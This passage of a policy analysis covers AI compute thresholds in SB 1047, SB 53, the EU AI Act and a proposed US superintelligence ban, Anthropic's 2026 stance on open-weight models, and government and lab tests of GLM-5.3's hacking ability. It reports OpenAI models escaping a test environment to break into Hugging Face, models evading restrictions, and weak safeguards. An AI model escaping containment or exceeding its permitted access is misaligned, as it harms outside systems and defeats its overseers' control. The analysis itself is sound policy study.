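| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
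| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

None of the four later models reached a twentieth of SB 1047's compute limit, and DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at under $6 million. The bill would not have covered any of them. Howard and Ng had good reason to expect that it would, since the compute used to train the largest Llama model had grown 45-fold in a year, and another increase of that size would have taken it far past the 10^26 limit. But the next releases they were worried about turned out to be smaller.

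SB 1047's sponsors would have had less reason to be pleased, because an exemption they meant for weaker models would have covered stronger ones too. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests that DeepSeek published, with less than a tenth of the training compute. The bill would have been a bigger concession to open developers than either side expected in the summer of 2024.

### The veto and California's 2025 law

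The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

His main objection was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it took no account of whether people were using a model in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems behave. Wiener had offered the exemption for smaller models as a reassurance, but the governor treated it as a defect. The estimates above suggest he was right that compute is a poor guide to danger, although he wasn't asking for a lower limit.

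A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, now counting any later training by the same developer, and drops the cost test. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain before releasing a new model how they assessed its risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 has no shutdown duty and does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

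This second change is a much larger concession to open developers than any exemption for small models. Under SB 1047, a developer above the limit might have had to withhold its weights. Under SB 53, it can publish them if it discloses how it weighed the risk and follows its own plan. In Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's terms, California adopted the process rules and dropped the substantive one, which some advocates had wanted as a way to stop dangerous releases.

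### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act has a more explicit exemption for open developers. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models can skip the first two.

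To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, doesn't accept licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to negotiate separate terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires separate terms for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the model doesn't qualify even though its weights can be downloaded.

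The exemption saves a small team some paperwork, but weaker open models would be legal without it, because the Act also lets closed developers release comparable models. An advocate who supports the exemption therefore gives up little, and an open developer gains less from it than one might expect from an exemption.

Developers lose the exemption when their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They then have to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks they find, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download. Developers may still release these models openly under the Act, but they remain responsible for risks that are much harder to reduce after release.

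Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B are above 10^25 FLOP. The four later models in the table are below it on these estimates, which leave out training after the main run. The largest open-weight models of 2026 probably exceed it too. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 33 trillion tokens, and Alibaba was already training on 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can examine a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. A withdrawal order couldn't recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded,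 so a regulator worried about a powerful open-weight model has a strong reason to step in before release.

### A bill that would reach models already in use

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a very different approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026 but has not become law. The bill would permanently ban any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more.

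That is almost exactly the European threshold, but the consequences of crossing it would be much harsher. A European developer above 10^25 has to test and report, whereas an American one would have to stop and would need a federal charter after the pause.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On the estimates above, he is right, since developers could carry on with models the size of DeepSeek-V3. But the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's examples include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Fairly small models can deceive people, so staying under 10^25 operations may not keep a developer safe.

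Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that Sanders's bill already covers leading models. The bill bans any system that displays even one of six listed traits, the first of which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait.

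This is a strong argument, even though Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, because it relies on the sponsors' own description. A defender of the bill could reply that a press release isn't a statute, and that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, which current models don't do. A court might accept that reply, but few developers would want to depend on it when violators could face up to 20 years in prison and the criminal penalties, as Reason notes, extend to people who were merely reckless.

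Reason's article is mainly about the large AI companies, but the bill could have wider consequences for open weights. It would make it illegal to possess a banned system as well as to develop, fund or deploy one. Customers of a closed model don't possess it, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model does, including every university or law firm that keeps a copy. If an open model had one of the six traits, the ban could apply to all of them, though prosecutors would presumably still have to show that a particular user had been at least reckless.

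Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Open-weight models are the easiest to modify, so their status would have depended on what the most skilled user could turn them into. This would have been even stricter than the bill itself, which Stan reports has a narrower definition.

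Not all safety advocates endorse the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was needed. Declining to endorse a bill like this is a modest concession to open developers, and an advocate gives up more by doing so now than in 2023, because members of Congress are now offering the stricter option. Casar himself has since called for a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which might leave most users of open models alone, depending on how he defines it.

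### Who can move each limit

Ng also complained that SB 1047 let an unelected body arbitrarily change the amount of retraining that brought a model under its oversight, so a small team might suddenly need an auditor. The final bill did let a state agency raise or lower both compute limits every year from 2027. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, federal standards, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, had to approve the new limits.

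But the agency could not change the cost limits, which the legislature wrote into the statute and adjusted only for inflation. If the agency set the compute limit at C operations and one operation cost p dollars, the bill would have applied to original models above

max(C, $100 million ÷ p).

Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 operations. Then $100 million buys 10^26, and the agency could have cut C to 10^23 without covering any more models. If the price of computing halved, the effective limit would have risen to 2 × 10^26 even if the agency did nothing. The $10 million floor for retraining worked the same way, so Ng's small team faced little risk under the final text.

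This comes close to what a critic of restrictions had asked safety advocates for in 2023, a limit that rises by default. It was also a real sacrifice for them. Training methods keep improving, so $100 million buys a more dangerous model each year, and only the legislature, not the agency, could have lowered the limit in response.

SB 53 drops that protection. It has no cost limit, so more models will cross the 10^26 threshold as computing gets cheaper. Only the legislature can change the threshold. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but lawmakers can ignore its recommendations. The revenue test still protects small developers from the heaviest duties.

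The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act requires it to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also place an individual model below 10^25 in the systemic-risk category, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in that category.

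The Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. Meta could reasonably argue that Llama 3.1 405B no longer qualifies, because it is now far behind. A developer whose open model had nearly caught up with the best closed ones would have a much weaker case, even if tests found nothing dangerous in any of them. The European rule is therefore likely to loosen for old open models but stay strict for the ones that open developers most want to release.

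Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition depends on how dangerous the paused models are. If Congress created the department but underfunded it, the pause could continue for years, and an open developer could not end it by passing a safety test.

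## Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it stood to gain more than most safety advocates from restrictions on open-weight ones. In July 2026, officials in Washington were considering measures that could have removed some of its cheapest competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came out against a ban but declined to join the rest of the industry in publicly defending open weights.

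### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

On July 16, the Beijing company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and claimed that it competed with Anthropic's Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) called the most advanced model then widely available. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40 percent less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the weights on July 27.

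Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published four days after the launch, reported that parts of the government were again interested in restricting Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese labs on a trade blacklist, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had stopped those plans, but some of those colleagues had since left. One anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Axios did not name the labs.

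The New York Times later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Those restrictions could be something other than a ban, such as sanctions on companies that copy American models, and Anthropic openly wanted action against copying. The report doesn't prove Amodei's later denial false, but it is a good reason to read the denial carefully.

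Twenty-five companies published the open letter defending open weights on July 24. OpenAI and Google signed that weekend, but Anthropic never did. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 signatories by early August. The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

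### What Amodei accepted and what he disputed

Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on July 27. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights the same day (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

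The word "ban" could mean several things that month. Officials were considering whether to stop American businesses from using Chinese models, and Amodei argues directly against that. He also denies wanting to prohibit open-weight models "as a category". Neither statement rules out blocking a particular model for failing a safety test.

His argument against a ban on business use is good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether American companies use Chinese models, or even on whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones here, but legitimate American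 businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He admits that a ban on business use would mostly protect companies like his from competition.

But this is only an argument against restricting use. If a rule stopped a developer from publishing the weights, an attacker would have no file to download. Open developers therefore can't use Amodei's reasoning against limits on release, the issue they have been fighting safety advocates over since 2023.

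Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter. He accepted that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and increase competition "at least for some use cases". He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that attackers would benefit more in biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

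Microsoft and the other signatories were more cautious than Amodei's summary suggests. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and their example of attackers and defenders came from computer security. They didn't discuss biology, so each side could be right about its own example. The two sides disagree more directly about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release, because nobody can recall the weights after the harm has happened.

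An incident that July supported the signatories' position on computer security. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, American closed tools then refused to analyse the attacker's code, so GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was used to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. One case can't show who gains more overall. A closed developer could also have helped by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, and Anthropic already runs such a programme, Project Glasswing.

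### What he asked for

Amodei proposed three measures that he thought would address his fears better than a ban. He said the government should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, deter large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Chip controls and action against distillation would apply whether or not a model was dangerous. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If both measures worked, Chinese developers would fall further behind and the best open models would be weaker, including the harmless ones he calls a public good. A startup that relies on Kimi K3 would still be better off than under a ban because it could keep using that model, but the next model would be a smaller improvement.

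The signatories and Amodei both wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for distillation. The signatories were worried that officials would treat an ordinary training technique as theft, whereas Anthropic feared that it couldn't stop the theft alone. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic had accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily exceed. Anthropic concedes in a footnote, according to PPC Land, that it can often identify the accounts only after much of the copying is done.

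### What happens to an open model that fails

Amodei's post doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails a safety test, but he had given a general answer in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed regulating the most capable models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block anything.

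Anthropic (2026) published a framework with the details alongside the essay. It has no separate rules for open-weight models, so we have to work out how the general rules would apply to them.

Suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons, and an evaluator first checks whether the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place. A closed developer with an equally capable model might pass because it controls its own service, but an open developer gives up that control on release. Anthropic wants officials to hold equally capable models to the same standard, which in this case would let the closed developer sell its model and stop the open developer from publishing.

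The open developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model, offer the model only as a service, or withhold it. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer, and cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. Until such methods work, mandatory tests backed by a power to block release would have the same effect on this model as a ban. Marks said much the same about his own proposal in 2023.

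In July Amodei asked for tests before release, but under the June framework the evaluation could come after it. The outside evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which is due every six months, and the government agency acts on the risk from models "as deployed". The agency could fine the developer, restrict access to the model, or bar the developer from releasing further covered models until it corrects the violation. Once people had the weights, restricting access would achieve little and the developer could not correct the violation. On a literal reading, the agency could therefore block the developer's later models indefinitely.

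This is probably an oversight, since Anthropic offers these remedies as options for lawmakers and suggests letting courts review them. The company seems to have had closed models in mind. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and elsewhere in the framework Anthropic warns that a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if someone can steal or quietly copy it.

Most open developers would never face these problems, because the framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At the illustrative price used for SB 1047, 10^18 operations per dollar, a startup could spend $100 million training a model with ten times that much compute and remain exempt, as long as its AI revenue and total AI research spending stayed below those thresholds. The exemption is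 generous, perhaps too generous for someone worried about biological weapons. It also fits poorly with the July post, where Amodei wants tests for "all sufficiently capable models".

Testing would be harder to require of Chinese developers. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. Without an agreement, an American company might have to withhold a model while the Chinese developer Moonshot published a comparable one. Anyone could then download Moonshot's model, including the people the tests were meant to stop.

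### Whether the statement was ambiguous

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called Anthropic's support for models without dangerous capabilities "ambiguous". As far as he could tell, Anthropic hadn't addressed the industry's expectation that open models would be dangerously good at hacking within a year, except by inviting readers to draw the obvious conclusion.

Amodei wrote in the post that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, and that nobody should decide this in advance. He thus explained how he wants officials to find out whether a model is dangerous, but not how good at hacking it would have to be. In the main text, he also didn't say whether Kimi K3 was already too good, even though its weights came out that day. Anthropic returned to the subject in a later report on another open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

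Amodei was a little more specific in an August 15 post on X, reproduced in The Code. He said he was very supportive of the Trump administration's reported approach of testing frontier models before deployment and open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier", but that he would have to see the details.

Closeness to the frontier is a poor measure of danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind by Raschka's estimate, would presumably need testing regardless of its capabilities. If closed models became dangerous and kept improving, an open model a year behind them might go untested despite also being dangerous.

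The approach Amodei praised also went further than the voluntary arrangement described ten days earlier in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Under that arrangement, companies could submit closed models for government review, and the White House specified that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

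David Sacks, the venture capitalist and White House adviser, thought Anthropic's motives were commercial. On July 19 he accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". After the letter came out, he wrote that they wouldn't stop "until they kneecap open source".

*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the argument resumed in August. On a podcast, Sacks again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Amodei replied in his August 15 post that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it favoured exempted companies with low revenue or training costs. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but thought open models only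 partly solved this because they also need a lot of computing power. He wanted "rules of the road" that left room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

The exemptions answer part of the charge. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure, though it doesn't think AI labs should set the thresholds alone. But the exemptions protect small developers, and the American companies most able to publish a frontier model are large. Meta and Amazon can afford the tests, but an open-weight model can't keep the safeguards that might help a closed one pass. Amodei's reply deals with the size of the developer and doesn't remove this disadvantage.

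Sacks responded to Amodei's post by comparing an AI regulator to the DMV, the state office that issues driving licences. He argued that models would have to wait for approval and the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. This worry is reasonable because the best open model is only about three months behind the closed frontier. If every American developer had to wait 90 days for approval, the gap between open and closed American models would stay the same, but a Chinese developer that didn't wait would gain three months on all of them. Kahn, defending regulation, notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its rules. But a three-month delay can do more harm to an AI developer than to a restaurant, whose menu doesn't usually become obsolete in that time.

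Capture is a less convincing explanation of the July post. A company that mainly wanted to eliminate open competitors could have backed the ban, or at least said nothing about it. If the Times is right, Anthropic may have asked for restrictions in private, which would make the post look more like an effort to limit the damage. It is hard to tell without knowing which restrictions, if any, it asked for.

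### Whether the danger is inside the labs

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, also thinks AI may soon be very dangerous. He disagrees with Amodei about where the danger lies, and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading lab during a test, much as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Closed models can also leak, because one takes up only a few terabytes and a single employee with access and bad intentions could copy it. He argues that open models come out after testing and after closed models of similar ability have been on sale for some time. He is most troubled that a few chief executives, whom nobody chose for the purpose, are making decisions for all of humanity.

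His point about leaks helps Amodei's case more than he intends. A leak is dangerous because it gives outsiders a copy that the developer can't control, and an open release does that too. If leaking a model would be a disaster, publishing it a few months later is safe only if defenders have used those months well.

His argument about accidents is stronger. OpenAI took around ten days to identify the Hugging Face problem, according to Mishcon de Reya, and keeping the weights closed did not prevent it. Amodei doesn't discuss this kind of accident in his July post, but his June proposals do cover it. They include loss of control as one of the four dangers and would require developers to report on substantially riskier models that they use only internally. Amodei also wrote in June that he worried AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments. Sanfilippo wants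 an international organisation to help judge whether models are safe, and Amodei wants outside evaluators, so neither would let a company clear its own model.

### What Anthropic gave up

Opposing the ban reduced Anthropic's expected revenue. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build applications on Chinese models, and a ban would have forced some of them to look for another supplier. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. If a ban had raised that by 1 percent, the company would have earned another $650 million a year.

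But Anthropic couldn't impose a ban by asking for one. Suppose its public support would have raised the chance of a ban by 5 percentage points. Its expected loss from withholding that support was then

0.05 × $650 million = $32.5 million a year,

or 0.05 percent of its revenue. Both percentages are invented, and the true loss could be several times larger. Backing the ban would also have set Anthropic against more than 200 companies, many of them possible customers, and that would have offset some of the gain.

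Amodei believed the ban would not stop attackers, so in his view opposing it sacrificed no safety. Anthropic did give up a possible commercial advantage. This is unusual for below-threshold support, where an advocate normally accepts some extra risk but loses no money.

Anthropic also lost goodwill by refusing to sign the letter, which makes its post easier to believe. OpenAI had been warning officials about powerful open-weight models, then signed the letter defending them within days, so open developers can learn little from its signature. Amodei was criticised for not signing but still agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control, so he probably meant it.

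His opposition to the ban was some help to American companies that use Chinese models, because officials who wanted a ban could no longer cite the most safety-minded of the large labs in support. It probably didn't decide the matter, since The Decoder attributes the administration's retreat to the wider outcry in Silicon Valley. The post did much less for developers who want to publish frontier models. Even a developer who thinks dangerous abilities are ten years away would have to weigh any benefit against the chip controls and the action against distillation, which would begin at once.

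After the July post, Anthropic would look dishonest if it called for a ban on all open-weight models. It would also have trouble arguing that a model is too dangerous simply because it is open, since Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that tests should decide. But he didn't specify a level of ability, a passing score, or what officials should do when the results are unclear. In June he had also written that much stricter rules might become necessary, "perhaps relatively soon". If an evaluator clears a powerful open model next year, its developer can cite the July post, but Anthropic can still argue that the test was too easy.

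## Open models that reached the disputed level in 2026

Most safety advocates who accepted existing open-weight models said they were worried about later ones. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was arguably the kind of model they were worried about. On some tests, it was almost as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had kept from general release in April largely because of its hacking ability. Few advocates had said exactly how capable an open model would have to be for them to oppose it, so it was unclear whether their support extended to GLM-5.3.

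### How closely open models followed in hacking

Raschka and Epoch AI measured the lag in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, estimated the lag in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI matched each of two open-weight models with an earlier closed model that did about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

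They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight call for an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated attack on a whole network. In one simulation, called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs.

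| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Lag | Progress through The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline lag of four to seven months is therefore the lag for GLM-5.2, the better of the two. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

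AISI trusts the short tasks more than the simulated networks because it has only a few networks, and a model that gets stuck in one may lack hacking skill or may just have lost track of a long plan. The networks are also easier than many real ones because nobody is defending them. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so a determined user could probably get slightly better results.

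The open models were also cheaper. A run through the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra runs help if the model sometimes gets past a difficult step, but not if it gets stuck in the same place every time.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much as NTIA called it a "policymaking runway" in 2024. But AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that were unusually large improvements. Kimi K3 apparently did not match them, since Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, reports that British and American government testers jointly found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the latest closed models. Z.ai's next model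 came closer to the closed models.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On August 14, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings in the meantime, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai had deliberately developed this ability by training the model on practice hacking tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, outscoring Anthropic's Fable 5.

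Z.ai also defended releasing the weights, saying that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe this as a challenge to the restricted access that Anthropic had chosen for Mythos. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program is unlikely to be on any company's list of trusted partners. Tests of Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, also lend its view some support. Aspen Digital cites evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 did well against leading closed models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, at half the cost.

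Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring systems.

The delay itself was probably too short to protect many people. By Commey's formula, if defenders again need six months on average, the chance that two weeks is enough is

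2/2.95 × (1 − e^(−2.95 × 14/365)) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percent, compared with 35 percent for a 90-day delay. Two weeks could be enough for a partner that only has to install a finished patch. It isn't enough to find flaws in old software, repair them and persuade thousands of organisations to update.

Some defenders had a longer head start, though. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April, more than four months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. The partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but attackers can still exploit each one until someone fixes it.

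*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's delay was still a real concession from a developer of open models. The company accepted that some models should not go straight to public release, which the Carnegie signatories called "precautionary friction". It did so when every week matters commercially. Z.ai itself decided how long to wait and when the model was ready.

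### What the outside tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. That ranking alone doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 is dangerous, because some open-weight model is always the most capable, even in years when none of them is dangerous.

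Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their own report on September 29. They compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which makes the results easier to interpret because Anthropic had already decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to offer to everyone. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had explained in May that one of the main reasons was the model's ability to build exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner doesn't want. Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and then combine those parts into a complete attack.

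One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives an AI access to a computer running software with a known flaw, which the AI has to turn into a working attack (Center for AI Safety, *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*). The flaws were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Anthropic ran all its tests in isolated environments, against targets created only for testing.

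The success rates were 12.2 percent and 13.7 percent, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, would be

√(0.122 × 0.878/410 + 0.137 × 0.863/410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The test therefore can't show that Mythos Preview is better. It can't show that the models are equal either, since a true difference of five or six points would also fit the results. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so many of the 410 attempts must have been repeats, and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

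Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks based on open-source programs. To succeed, the model had to take full control of what the program did next. GLM-5.3 managed this in 4 percent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Suppose each model had one attempt per task. A model with a true success rate of 4 percent would fail all 100 with a probability of

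0.96^100 ≈ 0.017,

so GLM-5.3's improvement on its predecessor is unlikely to be luck. The difference between 4 and 6 percent easily could be.

According to Vonk, Anthropic took the rise from zero to 4 successes in 100 attempts as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. It may have, but nobody had agreed on that threshold beforehand. A developer could reasonably reply that a model that fails so often isn't much of a weapon, though the failures would matter less to an attacker who can let it run all night.

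The most worrying result came from a less formal trial, in which a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Cheng and colleagues said a very similar ability in Mythos Preview had worried them. But this was a single trial, and because an expert ran it, it doesn't show what a beginner could do.

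Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak, whereas those on its own Claude models held up against the same attacks. It concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, but conceded that the same ability could help defenders secure their systems. A developer can quote that concession against anyone who treats GLM-5.3 as purely a weapon, whether or not the report settles which effect is larger.

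Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in finding GLM-5.3 dangerous, so it helps that others tested the model too. CAISI's ranking broadly supports Anthropic's findings, as does a test by the security research firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

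GLM-5.3's performance in these tests varied by task. It beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws, roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, and never completed 10 of Irregular's 13 longer attacks. An advocate could cite the exploit results to argue that GLM-5.3 is "dangerous at hacking" and should be opposed, or cite Irregular's results to justify tolerating it.

### What advocates asked for

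Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, nobody could recall them, so any useful demand had to be about later models or defence. Dario Amodei had two chances to make such a demand that autumn.

The first was Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, about two weeks after the weights came out. He argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

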